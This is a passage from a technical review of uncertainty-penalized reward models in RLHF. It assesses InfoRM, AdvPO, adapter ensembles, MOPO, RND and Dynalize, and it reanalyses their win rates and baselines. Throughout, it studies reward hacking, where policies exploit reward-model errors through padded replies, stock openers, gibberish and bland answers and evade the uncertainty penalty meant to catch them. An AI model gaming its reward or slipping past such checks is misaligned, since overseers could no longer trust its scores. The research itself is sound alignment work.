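An ordinary reward model with a KL penalty was a strong baseline on safety. With Qwen2.5-7B, it beat unpenalized InfoRM on harmlessness, winning 37.8 percent of comparisons and losing 29.7 percent. It also led on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen2.5-7B and on both safety sets with Llama3-8B, though by only 2 to 4 points. Miao and colleagues nevertheless describe InfoRM's results as consistently superior. Adding the latent penalty to InfoRM turned its 4.0-point deficit against this baseline on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen2.5-7B into a 14.9-point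 lead.

### What AdvPO's gains come from

Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested their final-layer estimate and AdvPO in 2024 with 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models as both policy and reward model. They trained the reward models on real human preferences and set the KL coefficient to 0.05. They asked GPT-4 to compare each pair of responses twice, swapping the order the second time. If its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people decided by majority vote. Asking twice can reveal a bias towards one position, which randomizing the order would only average out.

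The simplest test of the estimate subtracts each response's own uncertainty during PPO. Against ordinary PPO, this policy won 33.5 percent of comparisons and lost 27.0 percent on Anthropic's dialogue data. On the Reddit summaries in TL;DR it won 50 percent and lost 30 percent. The samples were small, with 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts. If w is the share of wins and l the share of losses on n prompts, the standard error of the difference is

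√( ( w + l − (w − l)² ) / n )

The 95 percent interval for the lead is therefore about −4 to 17 points on dialogue and 3 to 37 points on summaries. The dialogue result is compatible with no effect, and it would take about 550 prompts for the interval around a 6.5-point lead to exclude zero.

AdvPO also changes the objective and adds reference responses, which the researchers took from the preferred answers in the dataset. They compared it with six other policies. The "share" columns give the share of non-tied comparisons that AdvPO won, so a lower number means a stronger opponent.

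| Opponent | Dialogue: AdvPO won / lost | Share | Summaries: AdvPO won / lost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 61% | 75 / 18 | 81% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 59% | 55 / 39 | 59% |
| PPO with a separate penalty for each response | 36.0 / 24.5 | 60% | 67 / 30 | 69% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 54% | 74 / 17 | 81% |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, penalized | 43.0 / 30.5 | 59% | 77 / 20 | 79% |
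| Ensemble of five adapters, penalized | 65.5 / 19.0 | 78% | 84 / 16 | 84% |

Comparing AdvPO with PPO plus reference responses best isolates the effect of the adversarial penalty, because both policies use the references. AdvPO led by 10.5 points on dialogue and 16 on summaries, but the intervals from the formula above both include zero, though the dialogue interval only barely does.

On summaries, the reference responses appear to matter most. AdvPO beat the version without references by 57 points, the same margin by which it beat PPO. This suggests that without references the adversarial objective was no better than ordinary PPO on summaries, and perhaps worse than penalizing each response separately, the method it was meant to improve on. On dialogue, however, AdvPO without references was the strongest of AdvPO's six opponents. Zhang, Ton and colleagues never compared this version directly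 with PPO or with separate penalties, so its ranking depends on these indirect comparisons.

The strongest baseline against AdvPO on summaries was PPO with reference responses, which uses no uncertainty estimate. In ordinary PPO, subtracting the reference answer's reward shifts the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is optimal. It presumably helps by making the training signal less noisy. Much of AdvPO's lead over PPO on summaries may therefore have little to do with uncertainty.

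The choice of checkpoint also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers used the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, as scored by the same reward model that the policy could exploit during training. For AdvPO, they looked for a high validation reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty. They could have applied this rule to PPO too, since the final-layer estimate can be used to monitor any policy. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from a better choice of checkpoint.

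The researchers also compared AdvPO with PPO in a gold-proxy experiment, without a KL penalty in either run. PPO's gold reward eventually fell, while AdvPO kept a high gold reward and stayed close to the reference policy. A KL penalty or earlier stopping would also have kept PPO close to the reference policy, so this experiment doesn't show that AdvPO does better than PPO with either of these.

### Adapter ensembles and direct preference optimization

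Zhai and colleagues reported that UP-RLHF, which bases its penalty on a diverse adapter ensemble, reduced overoptimization. The results were much less favourable when Zhang, Ton and colleagues compared an adapter ensemble with AdvPO. They trained five adapters in two ways, one following the original method and one varying only the random seeds, and reported the better version for each dataset. On dialogue, AdvPO won 78 percent of decided comparisons against the ensemble but only 61 percent against PPO with no uncertainty penalty, so the ensemble probably did worse than no penalty. On summaries, AdvPO won 84 percent against the ensemble and 81 percent against PPO.

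This shows that the benefit may disappear when the implementation changes, but it doesn't necessarily refute the original result. Zhang, Ton and colleagues had reason to tune their own method more carefully than a competing one, and a poorly chosen penalty coefficient could produce the same failure.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) applied a penalty to DPO that weakens the training signal from pairs for which the preference is uncertain. In tests on Anthropic's dialogue data with GPT-2 Medium (about 355 million parameters), this method performed better overall than ordinary DPO. The uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble, so the result provides little evidence about estimates from a single model. Because ordinary DPO draws no new responses from the policy during training, the penalty guards against unreliable training pairs,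 not against newly discovered ways to exploit a reward model.

### The missing baselines

A developer could often limit overoptimization without an uncertainty estimate, by tuning the KL coefficient, stopping earlier or using a larger reward model. An uncertainty penalty is worth adding only if it improves on these alternatives.

| Trial | Policy size | Reward model size | KL coefficient tuned for the baseline | Baseline stopped at its best point | Larger reward model at equal cost |
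|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, best-of-N | 3 billion | About 1 billion or less | Doesn't apply | Yes, best N | No |
| Yang and colleagues, best-of-N | 1.4 billion | 70 million | Doesn't apply | Yes, curve over all N | No |
| Sun and colleagues, PPO | 3 billion | 8 billion | No | Yes, chosen by the judge | Penalty costs almost nothing |
| Miao and colleagues, PPO | 7–8 billion | 7–8 billion | No, one setting | No | Penalty costs almost nothing |
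| Zhang, Ton and colleagues, PPO | 7 billion | 7 billion | No, fixed at 0.05 | Only by proxy reward | Penalty costs almost nothing |

The missing KL comparison is the most serious gap for policy training. Gao and colleagues found that a larger KL coefficient acted much like early stopping, so Sun and colleagues' comparison of best checkpoints partly fills this gap. Miao and colleagues show that a single KL setting can be nearly as good as the latent penalty on one kind of prompt and far worse on another. A fair test would train the baseline with several KL coefficients and compare each method at its best.

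A larger reward model is a relevant alternative mainly to methods that add substantial computation. PURM, InfoRM's latent penalty and the final-layer formula add almost no computation to scoring a response, so a reward model that used the same total computation would be about the same size. Caution needs a pass through its predictor, which Yu and colleagues say takes the same order of computation as evaluating the reward. A developer could use that computation for a larger reward model instead.

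The results of Zhang, Ton and colleagues allow a rough comparison between a penalized ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, about 9 billion parameters in total, and a single 7-billion-parameter reward model with no uncertainty penalty. AdvPO won 59 percent of the decided dialogue comparisons against the ensemble and 61 percent against PPO with the single model. On summaries it won 79 and 81 percent. The single larger model therefore did about as well as the ensemble.

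The per-response final-layer penalty beat that ensemble by 8.5 points on dialogue and 38 on summaries. But the two policies had reward models of different sizes, so the difference could come from the quality of the reward, the quality of the uncertainty estimate, or both. A policy trained against an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models would have separated these effects, but Zhang, Ton and colleagues didn't include one.

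A single-model penalty would be useful even if it only matched the ensemble's performance, because it could save a lot of training time. On eight A100 GPUs, the gold-proxy experiment took about a day for reward modelling and two days for PPO. Training five reward models of that size one after another would raise the total from about three days to seven, not counting the extra scoring during PPO.

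### Scale and independent tests

The largest policy in these trials has 8 billion parameters. Zhang, Ton and colleagues say that tests at around 70 billion would be interesting but were outside their scope. These results are hard to extrapolate to larger models because a larger reward model may have fewer errors to exploit, which leaves less for a penalty to correct, but a more capable policy may find more of the errors that remain.

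The results above for caution, the Bayesian adapter, PURM, InfoRM's latent penalty and AdvPO all come from the groups that proposed them. None of these five trials used another's penalty as a baseline. Sun et al. and Miao et al. published after AdvPO but compared their methods mainly with ensembles and other ways of training a reward model.

Ensemble penalties have had more outside testing, with less impressive results than the original ones. Coste and colleagues found that a variance penalty removed the decline in gold reward. In a 2025 trial by Sun and colleagues, the same penalty delayed the peak from step 640 to step 896 but gave a slightly lower win rate than an ordinary reward model. It seems to have slowed overoptimization without producing a better policy.

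The ensemble may have been at a disadvantage in that trial. Sun and colleagues compared several penalty coefficients for PURM but took the ensemble's coefficient of 0.5 from earlier work. Because the strength of a variance penalty depends on the scale of the rewards, that value may have been wrong for their reward models. Single-model penalties could likewise lose some of their reported advantage when other groups test them with default settings.

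The side-by-side comparison in *RewardUQ* can't show which penalty works best in practice, because it involved no response selection or policy training.

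## When the policy exploits the uncertainty estimate itself

A policy trained on r̂ − λu can increase this objective by raising r̂ or lowering u. If u is too low for some overrated responses, training rewards the policy for producing them. The damage depends on how many such responses there are and how thoroughly the policy searches.

### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows.

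1. The penalized reward is itself a learned score.
2. Its uncertainty term has errors, so some overrated responses get too small a penalty.
3. Optimization selects responses whose total score is too high.
4. Penalized optimization therefore favours the exploits that u misses.

The penalized reward is a learned score under every method. Final-layer formulas and distance scores need no trained uncertainty network, but they use an embedding that the reward model learned. We can also safely assume that u has errors. If g is the overestimate r̂ − r*, the penalized reward exceeds the gold reward by g − λu. This error would be the same for all responses only if u tracked g perfectly, and u can't do that when g comes from a wrong rule that the training data supports.

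The step about selection is true but weaker than it sounds, because the penalty can improve the choice even though the winner's penalized reward is still too high on average. If noise and true quality have equal variance, as in the earlier example from Gao and colleagues, a penalty that removes three quarters of the noise variance raises the share of any lead in score that reflects true quality from 50 to 80 percent. Any exploits that the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues missed also did little harm in best-of-N, where the gold reward did not decline.

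After heavy optimization, a low u is weaker evidence that the score is reliable. It may be good evidence for ordinary responses, but optimization selects for a high r̂ and a low u, so exploits that the uncertainty estimate misses are overrepresented among the selected responses.

### How many exploits get through

Suppose ten of the candidates for a prompt exploit the reward model and score 5, while ordinary candidates score at most 2. Suppose also that the uncertainty estimate flags each exploit with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that the penalty subtracts 4 points from each flagged exploit. The chance of flagging all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. In the other 65 percent of cases, at least one exploit keeps its score of 5, so best-of-N selects an exploit. Reducing that failure rate to 5 percent would require flagging 99.5 percent of exploits.

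Larger samples contain more exploits. If 1 percent of the reference policy's responses are exploits, best-of-N returns one with these probabilities:

| Candidates | No penalty | Penalty that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.6% |
| 512 | 99.4% | 40.1% |
| 5,120 | 100% | 99.4% |

If the penalty catches 90 percent of exploits, we can sample ten times as many candidates before reaching the same failure rate. This allows about log 10 = 2.3 more nats of optimization.

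These figures assume that the estimate misses each exploit independently, which is doubtful. Ten rewordings of one trick probably have similar embeddings, so the estimate will tend to catch all of them or none. If it always catches all or none, the chance that any escape is 10 percent instead of 65. If the ten exploits are five versions each of two tricks, the chance is 19 percent. But a shared miss also repeats across prompts. With independent misses, about 650 of 1,000 such prompts would end in an exploit. If every exploit uses the same trick, either all 1,000 prompts would end in one or none would.

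Reinforcement learning changes the calculation again, because the policy learns from each success. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective with β = 0.1, an uncaught exploit that scores 3 points above ordinary answers has its probability relative to them multiplied by e³⁰, or about 10¹³. Even a type of exploit that the reference policy writes once in a billion attempts would then make up nearly all of the trained policy's output.

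In practice, training reinforces only what the policy samples, so a very rare exploit may never turn up in the about 100,000 responses produced by 200 steps of 512 each. However, the policy can approach such an exploit gradually. Among several versions of a trick, those with a lower u get a higher reward, so each update moves the policy towards versions the estimate penalizes less. The policy can reach an uncaught exploit this way if the penalized reward rises along some path from ordinary answers to the exploit. A smooth estimate may block many such paths, since responses close to a caught exploit also have a high u.

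### Three ways to keep the uncertainty low

The simplest way to exploit the estimate is to overuse something familiar, like the padded recipe that often won in training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling chatbot against a reward model alone. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. As with the spread of lists, a penalty computed for each reply would barely increase. They also trained a story-writing policy, and by the end almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

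A policy can also exploit feature collapse by finding bad responses whose embeddings match those of ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that one 70-billion-parameter reward model gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and that a 340-billion-parameter one rewarded answers without punctuation. They used a different reward model to expose each error, whereas an uncertainty estimate based on a single model has only the embedding that produced the high score. They didn't measure whether these answers had ordinary-looking embeddings, so it is unclear whether a final-layer or distance score would have caught them.

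The remaining way needs no overrated response at all. The policy can collapse onto bland, typical answers because these have the lowest u. With a KL term, the optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp( −λu(x,y)/β ) · exp( r̂(x,y)/β )

This is the ordinary RLHF solution with a reference policy that already gives more probability to low-uncertainty answers. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.1, and a specific answer has u = 1.0 while a bland one has u = 0.5. If the specific answer is better by 0.3 points and the reward model scores both correctly, training still multiplies the odds of the bland answer over the specific one by about 7, relative to the original reference policy.

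*Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) derives a similar equivalence for agents that learn from recorded data. Subtracting a novelty score is the limit of a KL penalty that pulls the agent towards a policy that favours familiar actions. In that limit, the term that rewards variety in the agent's actions vanishes. In RLHF, the KL term still preserves some variety unless β = 0, in which case nothing in the objective does.

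### Results from offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have tested uncertainty penalties for longer, mostly on simulated robots. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) trains networks on recorded data to predict a robot's next state and reward, then trains a policy inside this learned simulation. The policy can exploit the simulation's errors much as a language model exploits a reward model, so *MOPO* uses the reward r − λu, where u estimates the simulation's error.

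They prove that the learned policy π̂ satisfies, for every policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · U(π)

where J is the true return and U(π) is the total uncertainty that π meets in the simulation, with later steps discounted. The proof assumes that u is at least as large as the simulation's error for every state and action. That assumption rules out missed exploits, so the theorem can't answer the selection argument. In practice, Yu, Thomas and colleagues use the largest spread that any network in an ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that it carries no such guarantee.

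The penalty nevertheless raised the average score on 11 of 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert about 100. The exception, which the table includes, was the medium-expert data for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The table's last column comes from *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021), which searched for better settings.

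| Recorded data | Imitating the data | No penalty | MOPO | Penalty with new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 90.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 105.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 6.6 | 12.7 | 17.8 | 79.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 2.1 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 31.7 |

On the medium-expert data, the new settings kept MOPO's type of penalty but used λ = 39 and simulated runs of 43 steps. The original work tried only the values 1 and 5 for each. The poor result therefore seems to come from badly chosen settings rather than from a policy that learned to evade u. But the search apparently scored each setting in the true environment, which a developer with only recorded data can't do.

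MOPO also gives some evidence against the worry about bland behaviour. In one task, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah running, and the new reward was for jumping while running. The penalized policy scored 4,017 and the best recorded run scored 1,809, so the policy hadn't merely retreated to familiar behaviour. Without the penalty, the score was 2,971.

Lu and colleagues also measured how well several penalties ranked the simulation's errors. On recordings made by other policies, the rank correlation between an ensemble's standard deviation and the error was 0.82 for HalfCheetah and 0.79 for Hopper. They then trained policies in the simulation and kept those whose returns the simulation overestimated most. On these policies' trajectories, the correlation fell to 0.61 for HalfCheetah but stayed at 0.79 for Hopper.

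This is the closest thing to a direct test, but Lu and colleagues trained the exploiting policies without a penalty, so training did not favor errors with a low u over other errors. The correlation could be lower for a policy trained with the penalty.

The same study found that penalties were better at detecting large errors than at detecting states far from the recorded data. The ensemble's standard deviation had an area under the detection curve of 0.91 for the top 5 percent of errors and 0.83 for the top 5 percent of distances, where 0.5 is chance. Lu and colleagues link the weaker figure to feature collapse, but they also see a benefit, because the simulation is sometimes accurate far from the data and a policy can learn from such states if they aren't penalized.

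### The dispute over random network distillation

The prediction-error estimate behind caution comes from random network distillation (RND), which researchers in offline reinforcement learning have disagreed about. Rezaeifar and colleagues found that RND performed poorly as a penalty. Their experiments suggested it couldn't distinguish recorded actions from others, so they switched to the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it.

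*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test and got the opposite result. RND distinguished recorded actions from random or altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks. In the earlier project's public code, the predictor had two fewer layers than the target. That might explain the different results, but Nikulin and colleagues couldn't confirm which settings the project's published experiments had used.

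RND still failed when they trained an agent with it. To find out why, they removed the task reward and trained the agent essentially to minimize u. Recorded actions have the lowest u, so the agent should have learned to copy them. With most designs of the target network, u stayed well above its level on recorded actions, and the agent's actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones. The one design that avoided this used the robot's state to rescale and shift the features of the action. With that design, RND performed about as well as ensembles.

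An estimate can therefore do well on fixed data, such as the preference pairs in *RewardUQ*, and still fail once a policy optimizes against it. In this case, the agent couldn't get u low enough, which is the opposite of evading the penalty. The same failure may not occur with language models, because the robot's policy follows gradients through u, whereas PPO uses only the value of the reward.

The dispute isn't entirely settled. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) still argue in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* that RND often discriminates too weakly, and they replace its single random target with a distribution of random networks.

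### The missing test in language models

No study seems to have tested directly whether a language model learns to exploit a reward model in ways that keep u low. Researchers could test this with two gold-proxy runs, one with the penalty and one without, and track the share of overrated responses that have a low u in each. If that share rose faster in the penalized run, it would show that the policy was exploiting the estimate.

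Published trials of penalized training report gold rewards or win rates, which are only indirect evidence of whether the policy exploited the uncertainty estimate. AdvPO's high gold reward suggests that any such exploitation wasn't severe in that run, but it might have become severe in a longer one.

Yu and colleagues train the predictor once and then freeze it, whereas curiosity methods keep training the predictor as the agent explores. Freezing is a sensible simplification for best-of-N, where the policy never changes. It is an open question whether a frozen predictor would stay reliable if a policy were trained against it for thousands of steps.

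### A KL term or a refitted estimate

One reply to the selection argument is to keep a KL term alongside the penalty, so that the policy can't reach most of the missed exploits. Let p be the probability of some kind of response under the reference policy and q its probability under the trained one. The KL divergence must then be at least

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

Raising a one-in-a-million exploit to half of all responses requires a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats from the reference policy. Raising the share of responses that contain lists from 8 to 50 percent can require as little as 0.6 nats, and writing only the blandest fifth of the reference policy's answers requires log 5 = 1.6 nats. A KL term is therefore most useful against bizarre responses, which u is also most likely to flag. It is much less useful for preventing the policy from overusing familiar features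 or retreating to bland answers.

Another reply is to refit the estimate on the policy's new outputs as training goes on. Without new labels, this weakens the penalty on responses whose scores nobody has checked. Suppose the preference data contains nothing in some direction, so the final-layer formula gives u = 1 with τ = 1 and b = 1. Adding 99 of the policy's own responses in that direction reduces u to 0.1. Retraining caution's predictor on those responses would also lower its uncertainty estimate.

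Labelled comparisons can correct a reward model's mistakes, but one round of retraining may not be enough. Baldo and colleagues took the behaviours that their counselling policy had exploited, built about 15,000 comparisons that favour the reply without them, and retrained the reward model on these plus the roughly 30,000 original comparisons. A new policy trained against the retrained model still raised its score while its benchmark result fell, and the behaviours it exploited were mostly different. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons only went from 78.5 to 78.6 percent, so it would not have been a useful predictor of either outcome. They tried this only once, on one task, and without an uncertainty penalty.

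### Searching for exploits in advance

Bukharin and colleagues look for exploits before training the policy. They train an adversarial language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. Its reward is

r̂₁(x,y) − c · r̂₂(x,y)

as long as r̂₁ is above the reference policy's average for that prompt. The weight c was between 8 and 12. They keep responses with unusually large disagreement, pair each with a good ordinary response as the winner, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data. No human has to label them.

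For every test prompt in a gold-proxy setting, the search found a response that the proxy scored above average and the gold model ranked near the bottom. Ordinary overoptimization, run for three times as long as it took to reach the best policy, produced such responses for 1 percent of prompts. Human judges confirmed between 79 and 100 percent of the search's attacks on three public reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters.

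After two rounds of retraining, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with ordinary RLHF. In the gold-proxy setting, the best gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and milder decline. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

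Bukharin and colleagues also used their gold model to test whether disagreement indicates response quality. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among adversarial ones. They conclude that disagreement is informative only when it is large, and that penalizing it throughout training may mostly add noise. The −0.70 figure is ambiguous because the paper uses one symbol for both the disagreement and the search objective. If the correlation refers to the objective, it largely reflects how well r̂₂ predicts the gold reward. When the two models were weighted equally, the strict success rate fell from 93 to 16 percent, which also suggests that large disagreement alone doesn't make a response bad.

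The search has a more basic limitation as an answer to the selection argument. It looks for responses with high reward and high disagreement, whose scores a penalty on disagreement would lower anyway. The penalty misses exploits that both models overrate, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss these too. When the search stops succeeding, it has run out only of exploits that the models disagree about. A test of the penalized reward would instead search for responses with a high r̂ − λu that an independent judge considers poor.

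### Penalties that change during training

The method that Baldo and colleagues published in October 2026, Dynalize, replaces the fixed estimate with a list of penalties that changes as the policy does. The reward is

r̂(x,y) − λ · Σ_j h_j(x,y)

where h_j is 1 if the response shows behaviour j and 0 otherwise, and λ = 0.5. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and may describe one new behaviour that the reward model seems to favour wrongly. It has to find the behaviour in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller language model then checks every response against the list. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it any more.

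They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks and scored it on outside benchmarks.

| Task | Training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling (1 to 6) | Changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Story writing (0 to 100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Story writing (0 to 100) | Changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

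The gains at the best checkpoint are smaller than at the end of training, but they show that the method did more than replace early stopping. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have biased the results in the method's favour. For counselling, two other judges confirmed the advantage.

Dynalize can deal with exploits built on familiar features because it searches for patterns across many responses and doesn't depend on the reward model being uncertain. Replies that began with "Okay" became more common at first, as they had without penalties, then declined once a penalty covered them. However, a language model has to judge every response, which takes far more compute than a final-layer formula. The preferences of the model that proposes the penalties also become part of the objective. One of its penalties discourages unrequested explanations of why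 a symptom matters, which some patients might want.

The selection argument applies here too, because the policy can move to behaviours that aren't on the list or that the judge misses. In the counselling run, the system added 11 penalties in the first 100 steps and 9 in the second 100. Either the policy kept finding new exploits at nearly the same rate, or the model that proposes penalties reports problems whether or not there are new exploits. In story writing, the system added a penalty on excessive length at step 25 and had to add it again at step 45.

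Dynalize can act only after a behaviour has appeared in several responses, whereas an uncertainty penalty can lower the score of a strange response the first time the policy writes it. The two might work well together, but Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize only with training on the reward model alone.
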